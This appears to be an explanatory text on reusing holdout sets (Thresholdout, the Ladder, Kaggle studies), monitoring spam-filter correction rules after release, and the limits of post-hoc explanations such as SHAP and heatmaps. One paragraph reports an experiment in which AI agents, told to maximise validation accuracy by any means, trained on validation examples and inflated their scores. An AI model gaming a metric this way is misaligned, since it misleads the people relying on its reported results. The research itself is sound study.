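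2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold T, adjusted by some random noise, it returns the answer from the visible data. The engineers learn only that the two are close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise and the budget limit how much anyone can learn about individual holdout examples.

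To show the danger of reusing a holdout set in the ordinary way, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples with random labels, which no classifier can predict with more than 50% accuracy. From the features whose correlation with the labels had the same sign in both sets, they selected the 500 with the strongest correlation in the training set. A classifier built from these features was over 63% accurate on both sets, but only about 50% accurate on fresh data. With Thresholdout and T = 0.04, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy. In a second test, in which 20 features carried some information about the labels, the researchers still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

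For the invented filter, a threshold of 0.04 is too coarse. Suppose the 2,000 fresh messages are the holdout set, and the uncorrected filter is 95.0% accurate on them too. The rule raises accuracy to 95.9% on the development messages but only to 95.2% on the fresh ones. This 0.7-point difference is well below the 4-point threshold, so Thresholdout would almost certainly return 95.9%, and the engineers would not learn that the gain on fresh messages was 0.2 points rather than 0.9.

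A finer threshold requires more data. Taken literally, the paper's theorem requires about 5 million holdout examples to keep 50 answers within five points of the truth, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use. Their experiment worked with far less data, but without a guarantee.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning contests, in which people submit many classifiers and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder releases a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best score, so contestants can't learn from small random differences.

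One version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically. For each example, it subtracts the new classifier's loss from that of the best previous classifier. The average improvement must exceed s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of these differences. For the invented rule on fresh messages, the difference is 1 for the 16 repairs, −1 for the 12 new errors and 0 for all other messages. This gives s = 0.118 and a margin of 0.0026, or 0.26 points. The rule's gain is only 0.20 points, so the Ladder would repeat the old score. A gain of 0.9 points, as on the development messages, would have easily exceeded the margin.

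The margin corresponds to a significance level of only about 0.15. Blum and Hardt call their use of the test mainly heuristic, because it doesn't correct for the number of submissions. For the version with a fixed margin, they prove that the error in the best score grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) if the margin is chosen suitably. The number of submissions, k, appears only inside the logarithm, so even thousands of submissions add little to this bound.

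They also attacked the leaderboard with a method similar to keeping the best of 50 useless rules. They submitted random labels many times, kept the submissions that scored better than chance, and combined them by majority vote. An ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 labels gave this worthless combination a much better score than it deserved, while the Ladder's score stayed within the range expected by chance. Even with this protection, the Ladder's ranking of 1,785 real submissions to a contest about photo quality was nearly the same as the official one.

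Both methods require keeping individual holdout examples from the people who write the corrections. The methods can help engineers choose among corrections built on other data, but they can't protect a test set once the engineers have read its errors.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

Roelofs and colleagues found much less overfitting than the theory allows. They studied 120 classification contests on Kaggle, a website that divides each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the contest, and the private scores decide the winner at the end. If contestants had fitted their models to the public part, their private scores would have been noticeably worse than their public ones.

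In most contests, the two scores were close. Where the top submissions showed signs of overfitting, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy, even though one contest had more than 35,000 submissions. Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had larger gaps. One of these had a non-random split, and the other four had very few test examples or examples from very few people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum and question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable.

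This may not apply to hand-made repairs. Kaggle contestants received one total score per submission and never saw the test labels, so they couldn't see which cases they had got wrong. Most of them presumably trained general models, while a correction rule targets a few cases. And an error of just under one point hardly matters when classifiers differ by five points, but it could account for the entire 0.9-point gain the invented rule showed on the development messages.

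Experiments with AI agents support the distinction between scores and individual examples. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Claude develop models for eight tasks, such as classifying images and predicting text. The agents received only scores on a validation set, and on all eight tasks these stayed close to the scores on a hidden holdout set. The agents did just as well when told only whether each new model beat the previous best.

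In a deliberately extreme test, the researchers then gave agents access to individual validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents often trained on the validation examples, and some validation sets were small or had wrong labels added. The instructions changed along with the access, so the experiment doesn't show how much access alone contributed to the gap. Engineers who write a few rules would probably overfit less.

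Bertran and colleagues suggest that ordinary development rarely overfits because its results can be described briefly. A fresh agent given a description of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and no validation data matched the original model at 38 of 41 checkpoints. By this reasoning, a correction rule with three conditions can't memorise much. A list of domains could memorise one test message per entry if engineers copied it from the test messages, but not if somebody else had published it beforehand.

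Studies of general settings are also reassuring. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models for *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, choosing settings such as the learning rate on either validation data or the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated the results, but for 20 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset in their main results, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The ranking of the models barely changed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such overfitting in about 60% of the searches it examined. However, a setting like the learning rate affects every prediction, so it gives little opportunity to fix particular test cases.

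More detailed feedback makes a test set easier to exploit. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four collections of tests for language models by combining the answers of two models in thousands of random ways. The final combination ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials when they saw results for separate tasks, and in 49% when they saw only a total score. Engineers who track the error rate of every failure mode on one test set also get detailed feedback, although they aren't trying to exploit the test set. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

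Stricter testing can also lead to smaller gains. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies AI agents that repeatedly change themselves and test each change on the same data. The paper reports that one method still accepted 71 false improvements with 10,000 test examples. With 2,000 examples, a more cautious method accepted only 1.3 changes per run and gained 2.35 points, while REUSE, the method the paper proposes, gained 7.02.

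None of these experiments measured what happens when people read individual test errors and write rules for them. A fresh test set is still worth the effort, because the potential harm is about as large as the gains from typical corrections.

### Checks after release

A good result on fresh data covers only the weeks those data came from. Engineers can start collecting later evidence before release by running the correction in the background and recording what it would change, without applying the changes. The domain rule needs 74 cases, which would take about six weeks to collect this way.

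After release, how often a rule applies is the easiest thing to monitor because it requires no labels. Based on the fresh messages, the rule for "verify", a link and a known sender should apply to about 28 of every 2,000 messages. If messages arrive independently, the weekly count should be between 17 and 39 in about 95% of weeks. An alarm triggered by counts outside this range would go off by chance two or three times a year. A range of 12 to 44 would cause very few false alarms but would miss smaller changes.

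The number of messages a rule applies to can stay the same while the kind of message changes, for instance if frauds replace genuine notices. People therefore need to label some of the messages each rule applies to. A rule that refers messages to a person provides these labels automatically. For a rule that delivers messages straight to the inbox, the engineers should check a random sample rather than rely on complaints, because recipients who don't recognise a fraud won't report it. The engineers should also check a sample of messages that no rule changes, to find new failure modes.

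Changes in the mail can be an early warning. For example, the share of messages that contain "verify" or come from known senders might shift when the company gains new customers. But some changes don't affect the features. In the invented group, frauds made up 20% of the development messages and 43% of the fresh ones. The development figure may have been low only because the engineers had picked a group with many errors, or criminals may have begun to fake known addresses more often. The features are the same either way, so only labels from later weeks can show which explanation is right.

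When the base classifier changes, the engineers should retest every correction on messages that were not used to build the new version or the corrections. A rule that applies only to scores above 0.95 would stop working if the new version scored the same notices 0.94.

A company that rents its filter may not hear about a new version. It can detect one by sending the filter the same messages every day and comparing the scores with earlier ones. The bank notice should score 0.953 every time. If it doesn't, somebody has changed the filter, and the engineers need to test their corrections again.

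## What explanations cannot prove about a classifier

People who find an explanation convincing may draw three different conclusions from it:

- The explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it describes how the classifier arrived at its output.
- The classifier uses *sensible* features, not shortcut features.
- The prediction is *correct*.

A faithful explanation can show that a classifier relies on features that aren't sensible. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. Given the backgrounds alone, the network predicted the matching animal 97% of the time. Attributions for its predictions accurately highlighted the background, even though the background doesn't determine whether an animal is a bird or a dog.

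A classifier can also use sensible features, such as the shape of the strokes in a handwritten digit, and still make a wrong prediction. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) shows a handwritten 6 that a network classified as a 0 because some zeros in its training data look like sixes.

The invented spam filter has the same problem. "Verify" and a link are reasonable signs of spam, but the filter still misclassifies most of the 30 messages in the group.

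### Classifiers built to hide a bias

An explanation's faithfulness is hard to establish. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that decided by a single sensitive feature and disguised them so that explanations would point to a harmless one. This is possible because LIME and SHAP depend partly on a classifier's outputs for artificial inputs, and the classifier may behave differently on those than on real ones.

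The sensitive feature was race in data on 6,172 criminal defendants and 1,994 US communities, and gender in data on 1,000 German loan applicants. The table shows how often the disguise removed this feature from first place in the explanation, and how often the disguised classifier gave the same output as the original biased one:

| Data | LIME: removed from first place | LIME: same output | SHAP: removed from first place | SHAP: same output |
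|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The LIME results are clear, because the disguised classifiers were exactly as biased as the originals. The SHAP results are weaker, because on the communities data the disguised classifier disagreed with the biased one in a quarter of cases. If the harmless feature agreed with race half the time by chance, that feature must have determined the output in about half of all cases, so the SHAP explanations were partly true.

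Engineers have no reason to disguise their own classifier, but a company that rents its spam filter can't rule out that the supplier disguised it. Comparing several explanation methods helps a little, since disguises built against LIME did not work against SHAP, though those built against SHAP worked against LIME to varying degrees.

### Planted faults

Explanations can also be unfaithful without any deception. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted several other faults in image networks. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top. Heatmaps from some methods hardly changed, including guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method) and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. A heatmap that stays the same when the upper layers are randomized can't show what those layers do. SpRAy clusters heatmaps from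 layer-wise relevance propagation, so engineers who use it should run this check on their version of the propagation method.

In another test, the researchers compared two networks' heatmaps for the same training image. One network had learned the image's correct label and the other had learned a wrong label. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods. Heatmaps are therefore unlikely to reveal mislabelled training data.

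The finding that heatmaps highlight a misleading background also needs qualifying, because the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cases where nobody knows what to look for in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs, and added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

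The researchers identified which networks relied on the tag by adding it to clean images and counting how often the prediction switched to the tagged class, rather than by using heatmaps. They called a network "spurious" if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time.

They then compared the heatmaps for tagged images with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. In each cell below, the first similarity is for networks that relied on the tag and the second is for networks that ignored it. (SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image.)

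| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag almost as strongly when the network ignored it as when it used it. The plain gradient marked the tag on dog pictures even more strongly when the network ignored it. A highlighted tag therefore doesn't prove that the network uses it. All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur.

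An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at clean images. The heatmaps of spurious and normal networks on these images had similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such heatmaps don't warn of an unknown shortcut. The lower similarities show that the heatmaps differed, but those of two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods on this task and argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

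*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that the choice of images people look at also matters. SpRAy could reveal the unsuspected blue padding because it searched all the aeroplane pictures. Someone who inspects only a few pictures without the padding cannot discover it.

### What an attribution says about nearby inputs

Engineers often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that many attributions can't answer this question in general. Their main result has four conditions:

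- The attribution method is *complete*, so its values add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
- The method is *linear*. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the same value as if its function stood alone.
- The feature can vary over an interval that extends beyond the neighbourhood of interest, and some of the baseline examples lie in the part of the interval outside that neighbourhood.
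- The possible models include enough piecewise linear functions to combine the same behaviour near the input with many different behaviours further away.

Two reasonably large neural networks can have the same SHAP or integrated gradients attribution for an input but behave in completely different ways near that input.

Suppose a spam score depends only on a message's length, which takes the values 1 to 5 equally often. With only one feature, the SHAP value for length must equal the message's score minus the average score.

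| Classifier | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 | Length 5 | Average | SHAP value at length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 |

Lengthening a message from 3 to 4 raises classifier A's score, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. The SHAP value of +0.1 is correct for all three, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

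The theorem limits how well any decision rule can do if it uses only the attribution. Suppose a user has to decide whether a model is type A or type B, and answers "B" with probability h after seeing an attribution of +0.1. The user is right with probability 1 − h if the model is type A and with probability h if it is type B. These probabilities add up to 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

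This is a worst-case result, because it requires the rule to work for every model in the class. Attributions might still be a good guide for the models people actually train, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for random polynomials and in experiments on eight datasets. The plain gradient is more reliable for very small changes, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline.

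The recommended approach is to define the question precisely and then run the model many times on changed inputs. In the example, the scores for lengths 2 and 4 are enough to answer the question immediately. Engineers use the same idea when they test a suspected cause by removing it.

The theorem doesn't cover the invented spam filter from the earlier sections, because a linear formula can't behave one way near an input and another way further away. But *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes a different impossibility result, in which attributions fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. The paper proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

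### Rankings that change after retraining

Correlated features also make explanations unstable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of feature importance can have all three of these properties when features are strongly correlated:

- It reflects the model that it describes.
- It stays the same when somebody retrains the model with a different random seed.
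- It puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

If two features carry nearly the same information, one trained model may rely mostly on the first and an equally good one mostly on the second. A ranking that reflects each model must then put the features in opposite orders, so it can stay the same across both models only if it allows a tie. This proof requires that training can produce both kinds of model, which is likely when the two features play symmetrical roles.

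Caraker and colleagues found that SHAP feature rankings were unstable between training runs in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models, which gives a better picture of the data but not of the base classifier whose errors the engineers are studying. This instability doesn't make a fixed classifier's SHAP values wrong, but engineers shouldn't expect a finding such as "the filter relies on links more than on 'verify'" to hold for the next version.

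### When an explanation is informative

A faithful explanation may still add little to what people already know. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, define what it means for an explanation to add information:

1. Start with a class of functions that the classifier might be, such as all decision trees with at most three levels.
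2. Keep the functions that give the same output for the input in question.
3. From these, keep the functions that would also have the same explanation.
4. Call the explanation *informative* if the functions left after step 3 are less flexible as a group than those left after step 2.

They measure flexibility with the Rademacher complexity, which is the average success of the best function in a class F at matching random labels:

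Rₙ(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are random inputs, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The formula uses the supremum because there may be no single best function. An explanation that excludes a few functions is still uninformative if the remaining ones can match random labels just as well.

The invented spam filter shows the best case. Suppose somebody knows that it is linear and knows the feature means, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. From the SHAP values of one bank notice, they can calculate all the weights:

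- contains "verify": 2.4 / (1 − 0.2) = 3
- has link: 1.2 / (1 − 0.4) = 2
- known sender: −0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = −1

The log-odds of 3 then give the constant, 3 − 3 − 2 + 1 = −1. One explanation has revealed the whole filter.

For larger classes of functions, an explanation may reveal nothing in this sense. The table gives the main results, which also assume that the inputs have a continuous distribution:

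| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| gradient | all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1 | functions whose gradients are limited in size and can't change too fast |
| SHAP values | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth, if n is large enough |
| a rule that usually guarantees the label | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth, if n is large enough |
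| a rule that always guarantees the label | – | decision trees of any depth |
| some input with the opposite label | decision trees of any depth, all continuous functions | decision trees of limited depth, if n is large enough |
| the nearest input with the opposite label | – | decision trees of any depth, all continuous functions |

SHAP values fail for deep trees because they depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A tree with enough tiny branches can match these outputs and still give almost any output on other inputs. The last explanation in the table is more useful because it guarantees that every input closer than the nearest one with the opposite label has the same label as the explained input. In practice, software usually finds a nearby input with the opposite label, not the nearest one.

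One objection is that people want an explanation of a single decision, not of the whole function. Günther and colleagues reply that explanation methods themselves test the function on other inputs, and that nobody can judge an explanation in isolation. The objection carries less weight for error correction, because engineers study one error to learn about similar inputs, and they can't do that from an uninformative explanation without further assumptions.

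The results have limits too. They show whether an explanation is informative, but not how informative it is. Most of the classifiers in earlier sections, such as sums of many small trees, fall between a single shallow tree and a tree of unlimited depth. Ulrike von Luxburg, who worked on the paper, had argued in a 2023 talk, recounted in a blog post by Jessica Hullman, that guarantees exist for simple models, where people hardly need explanations, but not for the complex ones where they do.

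Local rules that explain individual predictions can contradict one another. Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, describe rules that each hold for the case they explain but predict different classes where they overlap. Narrowing the conflicting rules reduced the paper's measure of contradiction by about 11% on average. Such contradictions are another reason not to copy a correction rule from the explanation of a single error.

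### Accurate predictions from meaningless pixels

Even when an explanation does describe the classifier, people may not be able to judge it. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the pixels that a network needs. Their method repeatedly blanks out the pixel that matters least to the network's confidence in its prediction, until only 5% are left. For the small pictures in CIFAR-10, that is about 51 of 1,024 pixels. The table shows the accuracy for one network design, ResNet18, and for people:

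| Who classifies | What they see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| original network | whole picture | 95.2% |
| original network | its chosen 5% | 94.8% |
| original network | random 5% | 10.1% |
| another copy, trained separately on whole pictures | the original network's chosen 5% | 25.8% |
| new network trained only on chosen pixels | chosen 5% | 95.0% |
| new network trained only on random pixels | random 5% | 51.3% |
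| four people | chosen 5% | 19.2% |

Carter and colleagues use the term *overinterpretation* for cases where a classifier confidently assigns a class based on pixels that mean nothing to people. The original network was slightly more confident on the chosen pixels than on whole pictures. People identified the class only a little more often than the 10% expected from guessing, even though the researchers used only pictures that the networks classified correctly and confidently.

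"Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies" argues that the chosen pixels contain real statistical patterns, because new networks can learn from them. But the original network's prediction determined which pixels were kept, so their arrangement may give away the class, as in label leakage. This would explain why new networks did well after training on these pictures, while a separate copy that wasn't trained on them did badly. Choosing the pixels at random avoids this problem, and a new network trained on those pictures still reached 51.3% accuracy. Pictures therefore contain useful patterns that people can't see, but 5% of the pixels probably don't contain enough of them for 95% accuracy.

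On ImageNet, the chosen pixels often lay outside the object. For a picture of a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. Such an explanation looks odd, but the prediction was correct. Conversely, an explanation method that favours shapes people recognise may produce a sensible-looking heatmap for a network that relies on something else.

A sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence that a prediction is correct. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time, and its explanations look sensible for 90% of its correct predictions and 80% of its wrong ones. The probability that a prediction is correct rises only to 95.5% if its explanation looks sensible, and is still 90.5% if its explanation looks odd.

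The number of pixels in an explanation may be a better sign of a wrong prediction than their appearance. Networks needed fewer pixels for wrong predictions than for correct ones, even though they were less confident in the wrong ones. But whether wrong predictions need fewer or more pixels depends on how researchers define an explanation. Wu and colleagues looked for pixels that keep a prediction the same when the other pixels change slightly, and found that wrong predictions needed more of them.

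### How explanations affect people's judgement

People who see an explanation may also become more willing to accept errors. Ford and colleagues asked 349 people to rate a network's readings of handwritten digits. Some participants saw the three most similar training images as an explanation, while others saw three unrelated digits. They rated how correct each reading was on a scale from 1 to 5:

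| Experiment | Wrong readings, no explanation | Wrong readings, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 165 people, network wrong in 3–60% of cases | 1.62 | 1.82 |
| 184 people, network wrong in 4–28% of cases | 1.24 | 1.40 |

Explanations made errors seem more correct in both experiments, as in an earlier study by the same research group. They made no significant difference to the ratings of correct readings. The effect was small, and most people still recognised the errors. Participants may have rated an error higher because they found it understandable, not because they thought it was right. Explanations did not make people trust the network more overall.

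Almost everyone can read digits, so the participants could see the right answer for themselves. The effect might be larger for fraud alerts or X-rays, but this experiment can't show that. It also used similar examples as explanations, so the results may not apply to attributions.

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy asked 159 people to judge whether a classifier's alerts were correct, with SHAP explanations for some tasks and without them for others. This comparison was missing when a graduate student judged network alerts from SHAP plots. The explanations made no significant difference to how well people did. They influenced how participants reasoned, but the classifier's confidence score remained the main source of evidence.

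People also had trouble judging whole classifiers from heatmaps. In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. With gradient or SmoothGrad heatmaps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. For networks with other faults, participants mostly based their ratings on the classifier's wrong labels and ignored the heatmaps.

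The 2022 study had 200 participants and told only some of them about possible shortcuts. Among those who weren't told, no explanation method led to a clear rejection of the faulty network. Among those who were, only TCAV did, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a named concept, such as "striped pattern", influences a class. It probably helped because it tests for the shortcut by name, but this requires someone to think of the shortcut first.

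### Uses that survive the criticism

Despite these findings, explanations can still suggest what might be wrong. If engineers test each suggestion by changing inputs and checking labels, a misleading explanation wastes their time but doesn't lead to a false conclusion. SpRAy's discovery of the blue padding and the discovery of a fault in hospital records through loss attributions both began with such suggestions. But engineers can't conclude from normal-looking explanations that a classifier has no shortcuts.

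Explanations can also support a specific suspicion about a visible feature. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing inputs that contain the feature and computing attributions for the class associated with it. Since attributions may highlight a feature that the network ignores, engineers should then add the feature to inputs that lack it and check whether the predictions change.

For simple models, attributions can be reliable on their own. The invented filter's SHAP values describe its calculation exactly, although they don't show whether its answer is right. SHAP values are also easy to interpret for models that add up separate functions of single features, as long as those functions aren't too complicated.

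Error detectors, second-stage classifiers and rules can use attributions even if the attributions aren't faithful. For example, a detector can use SHAP values as long as they differ between correct and wrong outputs, which engineers can measure on fresh labelled data.

An explanation alone isn't enough reason to accept or overrule a single prediction, or to certify that a classifier is unbiased. A rejected loan applicant also can't reliably use one to work out what to change. The bank can check whether a higher income would have led to approval by running the classifier again with the higher figure.
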